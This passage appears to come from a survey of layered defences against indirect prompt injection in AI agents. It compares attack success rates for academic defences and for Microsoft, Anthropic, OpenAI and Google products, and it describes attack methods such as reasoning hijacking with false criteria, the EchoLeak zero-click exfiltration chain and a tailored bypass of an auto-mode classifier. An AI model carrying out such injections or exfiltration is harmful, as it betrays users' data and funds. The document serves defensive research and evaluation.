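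One of the more promising in-context defences adds a random code to the names of the genuine fields and tells the model to trust only fields with that code. Across six models reading emails and similar records, it reduced attack success from between 31% and 43% to at most 3%. Accuracy on harmless records changed by less than one point on four models and fell by five to seven points on the other two. Deleting every character that could imitate the format stopped about as many attacks but reduced accuracy on all six models, from over 80% to around 70%. The random code could also work in an isolated reader, against an attack that isolation lets through, but the researchers did not test it there or against an attacker who adapts the whole text to it.

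Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, test attacks that change the grounds of a decision. Their injections supply a false criterion and apply it to the text that the model has to judge. The model carries out the user's task but reaches the wrong answer. The table compares these injections with the most successful of six ordinary attacks on the trained defences StruQ and SecAlign:

| Task | StruQ, best ordinary attack | StruQ, false criteria | SecAlign, best ordinary attack | SecAlign, false criteria |
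|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 18.1% | 47.3% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Detecting negative reviews | 11.0% | 56.1% | 3.7% | 22.8% |
| Detecting spam | 39.6% | 58.9% | 84.8% | 55.3% |

False criteria did better in four of the six comparisons. An ordinary attack did much better against SecAlign on spam, so removing the instruction is not always the attacker's best choice. In a separate test on Gemma 3 27B, sandwiching did little against false criteria, which changed over 94% of the model's correct answers.

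The attacked model also kept following the developer's other instructions. It used the required output format 98% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks reduced this to below 50%. Checking whether the model is still doing its assigned task would therefore reveal little wrong. Liu and colleagues found, however, that the model paid less attention to the developer's instructions during these attacks, which a filter based on attention might detect.

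The experiments cover classification, not tool use, but classification is a common task for an isolated reader. Suppose the clerk's assistant pays an invoice only if the reader classifies it as genuine. An email that supplies its own test for a genuine invoice could cause the reader to classify a fake one as genuine, and the assistant would then pay it.

### Channels that the layers leave open

Some attacks need no forbidden tool call. If the clerk asks for a summary of Hartley's email, a false summary can lead the clerk to make the payment by hand. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from its protections. A policy on tool calls has nothing to check, so any protection must come from the filter or the reader's own resistance. An in-context defence in the reader may therefore matter more here than it does for payments made by tool call.

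Asking a person to approve an action doesn't always stop an attack. In demonstrations by Choi and colleagues, coding agents asked for approval before running a command, but the explanation they gave the user relied on the attacker's false data. A careful user could approve the command for reasons that would be good if the data were real.

A program's behaviour can also leak information. Someone who can observe whether it stopped with an error, or which outside service it contacted, may be able to infer something about the private data it was processing. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in CaMeL itself. An in-context defence is of little use against them when the revealing behaviour comes from the acting model's program rather than from an injected instruction.

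### Adaptive tests with the outer defences on

No published adaptive test seems to cover a filter, an isolated reader and an in-context defence together. The newest large test, by Kurakin and colleagues, mostly measures the model's own resistance, because the researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, attacks succeeded on 13% of tasks within 150 attempts and on 34% within the full budget of up to 320. At the full budget, attacks succeeded on 99% of tasks against each of three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

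These results show what an attacker can do to the innermost layer of a layered system once the attacker's text reaches it. Attacks collected from human testers had succeeded less than 1% of the time when the researchers' colleagues at Google reused them on recent Gemini models. A model can therefore resist almost all reused attacks and still fail in a third of cases against an attack that adapts to it.

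A smaller experiment left the outer defences on and targeted Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older and much weaker model, on 80 AgentDojo cases. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacking model, the researchers broke six cases within 25 queries each, while a publicly available adaptive attack broke two. GLM-5.3 had beaten the same target about 89% of the time on the 100 invented tasks, with the outer defences off and 150 attempts. The difference can't be attributed to the outer defences, because the tasks and the number of attempts also changed. Running the same attacker on the same cases with those defences on and off would isolate their effect.

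## Layered defences in deployed products

Companies that sell agents already stack several defences, and some publish attack success rates with the outer defences on and off. These figures cover real products and involve newer models than most academic tests, but nearly all come from the companies themselves.

### Microsoft's two kinds of defence

In July 2025, Microsoft described how it protects products such as its Copilot assistant from indirect prompt injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

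| Defence | What it does | Microsoft's label |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened system prompt | Gives the model standing instructions that leave less room for injections | Probabilistic |
| Spotlighting | Marks or encodes untrusted text | Probabilistic |
| Prompt Shields | Screens outside text with a trained classifier | Probabilistic |
| Permissions and sensitivity labels | Limit which files Copilot can use | Deterministic |
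| Blocked exfiltration routes | Close known ways of sending data out, such as certain images and links | Deterministic |
| User consent | Leaves the final step to a person | None given |

The system prompt and spotlighting are in-context defences, and Prompt Shields is a filter. When the filter detects an injection, the application has to block the text or respond in some other way.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but says they aren't always available. For example, nobody can yet detect prompt injection deterministically. The company therefore assumes that some injections will get through and tries to design its products so that these do no harm. It keeps the probabilistic layers because they make attacks harder.

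The guarantees cover only the leak routes that somebody has thought to block. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image link, Microsoft blocked that route and looked for variants. The block is reliable for the routes it covers. However, Microsoft's own list of leaks includes one that would be hard to close this way, in which an outsider learns a single bit from whether the agent calls a tool.

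For the clerk with Hartley's email, a sensitivity label could stop Copilot from reading confidential invoices, but Copilot would still have access to the invoices the clerk needs it to read. Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the clerk has to send it and so has a chance to notice an unfamiliar address.

Microsoft explains the design but gives no attack success rates for it, so its account doesn't show how much spotlighting adds behind Prompt Shields.

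### EchoLeak

Microsoft had fixed a flaw in Copilot shortly before it published that account. *EchoLeak*, a 2025 case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how a single email could have made Microsoft 365 Copilot send a user's private data to an outsider without the user having to click on anything.

The attack got past several protections in turn. Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through. The model then followed the attacker's text, and the step that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed the kind of link the attack used. Finally, an image that loaded automatically carried the data out.

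Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks.

EchoLeak is evidence against the assumption that different layers fail independently. A classifier and a link remover work very differently, so ordinary attacks that beat one might seldom beat the other. But the researchers were looking for a text that beat both, and they could presumably test their attempts on Copilot itself and work on each protection separately.

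The link remover also seems closer to Microsoft's deterministic kind of defence than to its probabilistic kind. If so, its weak point was coverage, because a rule that recognises only some ways of writing a link will fail every time on the others. Among other changes, *EchoLeak* recommends isolating parts of the prompt from one another, improving filtering and sandboxing the model's output.

### Anthropic's results with safeguards on and off

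Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in 2026, gives the most detailed figures and describes two layers outside the model. Programs called probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode, a setting in some products, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Anthropic reports three tests:

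- **Coding:** 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, which had been optimising its attacks on these scenarios against earlier models.
- **Computer use:** 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, in which the model operates a screen. Shade optimised its attacks directly on the test cases.
- **Browser use:** 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, using attacks by professional testers. Anthropic built this test itself and ran it in its Claude Cowork product.

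The table gives results for models that reason before acting. The safeguards are the probes in the first two tests and auto mode in the browser test. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Model | ASR without safeguards | ASR with safeguards | Scenarios broken without | Scenarios broken with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
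| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 | 1 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 | 3 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 | 4 |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 | 0 |
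| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 | 0 |

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 gives a rough idea of how much a model's own resistance adds behind a detector. In the coding test, Opus 5 cut attack success relative to Opus 4.8 by 92% without the probes and by 91% with them. In the computer-use test, the cuts were 92% and 95%. Opus 5's advantage was about as large with the probes on, which suggests that the attacks they missed were not mainly the ones it handles worst.

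This is some of the best evidence from real products that resistance inside the model still matters behind another layer. It has some obvious gaps, though:

- Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in more than its training against injections.
- In the coding test, Shade had practised on older models, so its attacks may have suited Opus 4.8 better.
- Anthropic does not say whether the attacker adapted to the probes, and none of the tests includes an isolated reader.

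Mythos 5 is also an exception. In the coding test, the probes cut the success rate of attacks on it only from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 to about 33 of 8,000 attempts, and attacks succeeded in three more scenarios with the probes on. So few attempts succeeded, probably concentrated in a few scenarios, that I wouldn't conclude much from these differences. Perhaps, though, the attacks that work on Mythos 5 are the ones the probes miss.

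In the browser test, auto mode cut the attack success rate to zero or nearly zero for every model tested. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 succeeded about 30% of the time. Because the rates with auto mode are so low, the test can't show whether Opus 5's better resistance still helps when auto mode is on. Even if no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, attackers might still break about 2% of such scenarios, assuming the 129 are a fair sample.

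Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions. Checking different things should help, but Anthropic doesn't report separate results for each layer in this test, so outsiders can't check this claim. It also doesn't report benign utility alongside these figures, so it is unclear how often auto mode blocks legitimate work.

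### Older safeguards and repeated attempts

Results with "safeguards on" depend heavily on which safeguards a company means. In an earlier post about its Chrome extension, Anthropic compared two versions, using an internal attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment:

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
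| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards barely reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped over 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded. With no safeguards, Opus 4.5 had 42% fewer successful attacks than Sonnet 4.5, but with the improved safeguards it had only 26% fewer. The gap may have narrowed because the filter leaves harder attacks for the model, but with 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure, it could also be chance.

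Safeguards can look much weaker when an attacker has many attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, from a test where the model operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt percentages are consistent with 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the safeguards may have prevented the attack from succeeding in only three scenarios.

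The same model let through no attacks in a coding test, again with 200 attempts. Yet the newer Opus 4.8 let through 7.03% in the coding test reported with Opus 5. Either Opus 4.8 was less resistant or the test had become harder, so a company's scores from successive system cards don't necessarily form a trend.

Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model either. The company released two more in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

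### OpenAI, Google and outside benchmarks

OpenAI's published scores are harder to relate to layered defences. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own figures for that model as 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If robustness means the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. For the earlier GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, so any score it reports for them is a static result.

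Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows some comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the builders took from a public competition after removing duplicates and choosing attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
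|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have included some. This difference shouldn't favour Claude. But Anthropic ran and published the comparison, and the attacks did not adapt to any of the models.

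Google's best result comes from another Gray Swan project. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists attack success rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% for the worst model shown. Google DeepMind's own swarm of attacking agents, with up to 320 attempts per task, succeeded against Argon on 34% of tasks. The tasks were different, but given the gap, 2.3% may understate a determined attacker's chance of success.

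According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### When a tailored attack follows a zero

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Rehberger then wrote an attack specifically for this system, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

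Both results can be correct. The firm measured how auto mode handled a fixed set of scenarios, and Rehberger looked for an attack outside that set. His attack also never told the model to do anything harmful, so training a model to ignore planted instructions would do little to stop it. A small sample gives only a rough success rate, but one working attack shows that the true rate was not zero for every attacker.

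Companies could respond by testing more attacks, but a large number of attacks may rely on only a few ideas. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks found by two automated tools. PISmith, which had beaten most filters in earlier tests, supplied 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer supplied 4,282.

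The model trained on the larger collection was easier to attack. The most successful of three new attacks worked on 19 of 40 difficult tasks against that model and 11 of 40 against the other. Chance could explain a difference of eight tasks, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, which would teach a model to resist those tricks and little else.

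Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers with around 250 attempts broke at most 10% of the same 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

### Isolation in products

Neither Microsoft's account nor Anthropic's system card describes a product that keeps all untrusted text away from the acting model. Microsoft mentions FIDES, its isolation design, only as research, along with design patterns that it says can stop injections deterministically "in specific scenarios". Anthropic adds probes and an action classifier, but its model still reads the web page or email.

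Some companies may use isolation in their products without saying so. Those that don't use strict isolation probably avoid it because customers buy general assistants for open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever Hartley's email asks for", which strictly isolated agents handle badly.

In-context defences therefore have to do much more in these products than they would behind an isolated reader, because the model reads whatever the detector misses, in the attacker's own words, while it has access to tools.

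### Should the model count as a control?

In guidance from September 2026, security specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, set the rule that "the model is never the control", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They argue that anyone who can influence the model can get it to ignore its instructions, so a company shouldn't depend on those instructions to protect anything.

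They would put the protection in software that the model cannot change:

- The system that retrieves documents applies the user's existing permissions, so the agent never receives a record that the user couldn't open.
- A policy engine checks each tool call and refuses anything the policy doesn't explicitly allow. The authors consider this default refusal the most important part of the design.
- A person reviews every high-impact action, however confident the system is.
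- No single component has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders.

The clerk's assistant has all three capabilities in the last rule, since it can read private invoices, read strangers' emails and send messages. Dividing these capabilities between components would move the design back towards an isolated reader.

Microsoft also prefers defences that offer guarantees, limits permissions and asks the user to approve some actions. But it keeps spotlighting and hardened prompts because fixed rules can't cover every case and an extra obstacle makes attacks harder. Anthropic's newer models let through far fewer attacks, both with and without the probes.

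In practice, the difference is how much an agent may do unsupervised based on such results. Auto mode in Claude Code replaces user approval requests with an automatic check. SANS and AWS would still send high-impact actions to a person, and Rehberger's result supports this because a low measured rate did not predict what a tailored attack could do.

For the payment to Hartley, the stricter approach is better because a list of verified accounts blocks payment to the fraudster's account, whatever the model outputs. Document permissions would not help, since the clerk is allowed to read Hartley's email.

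The developers have a stronger case when the clerk asks only for a summary, because no policy on tool calls can catch a false summary. If the detector misses the injection, the model's own resistance is the only defence left.
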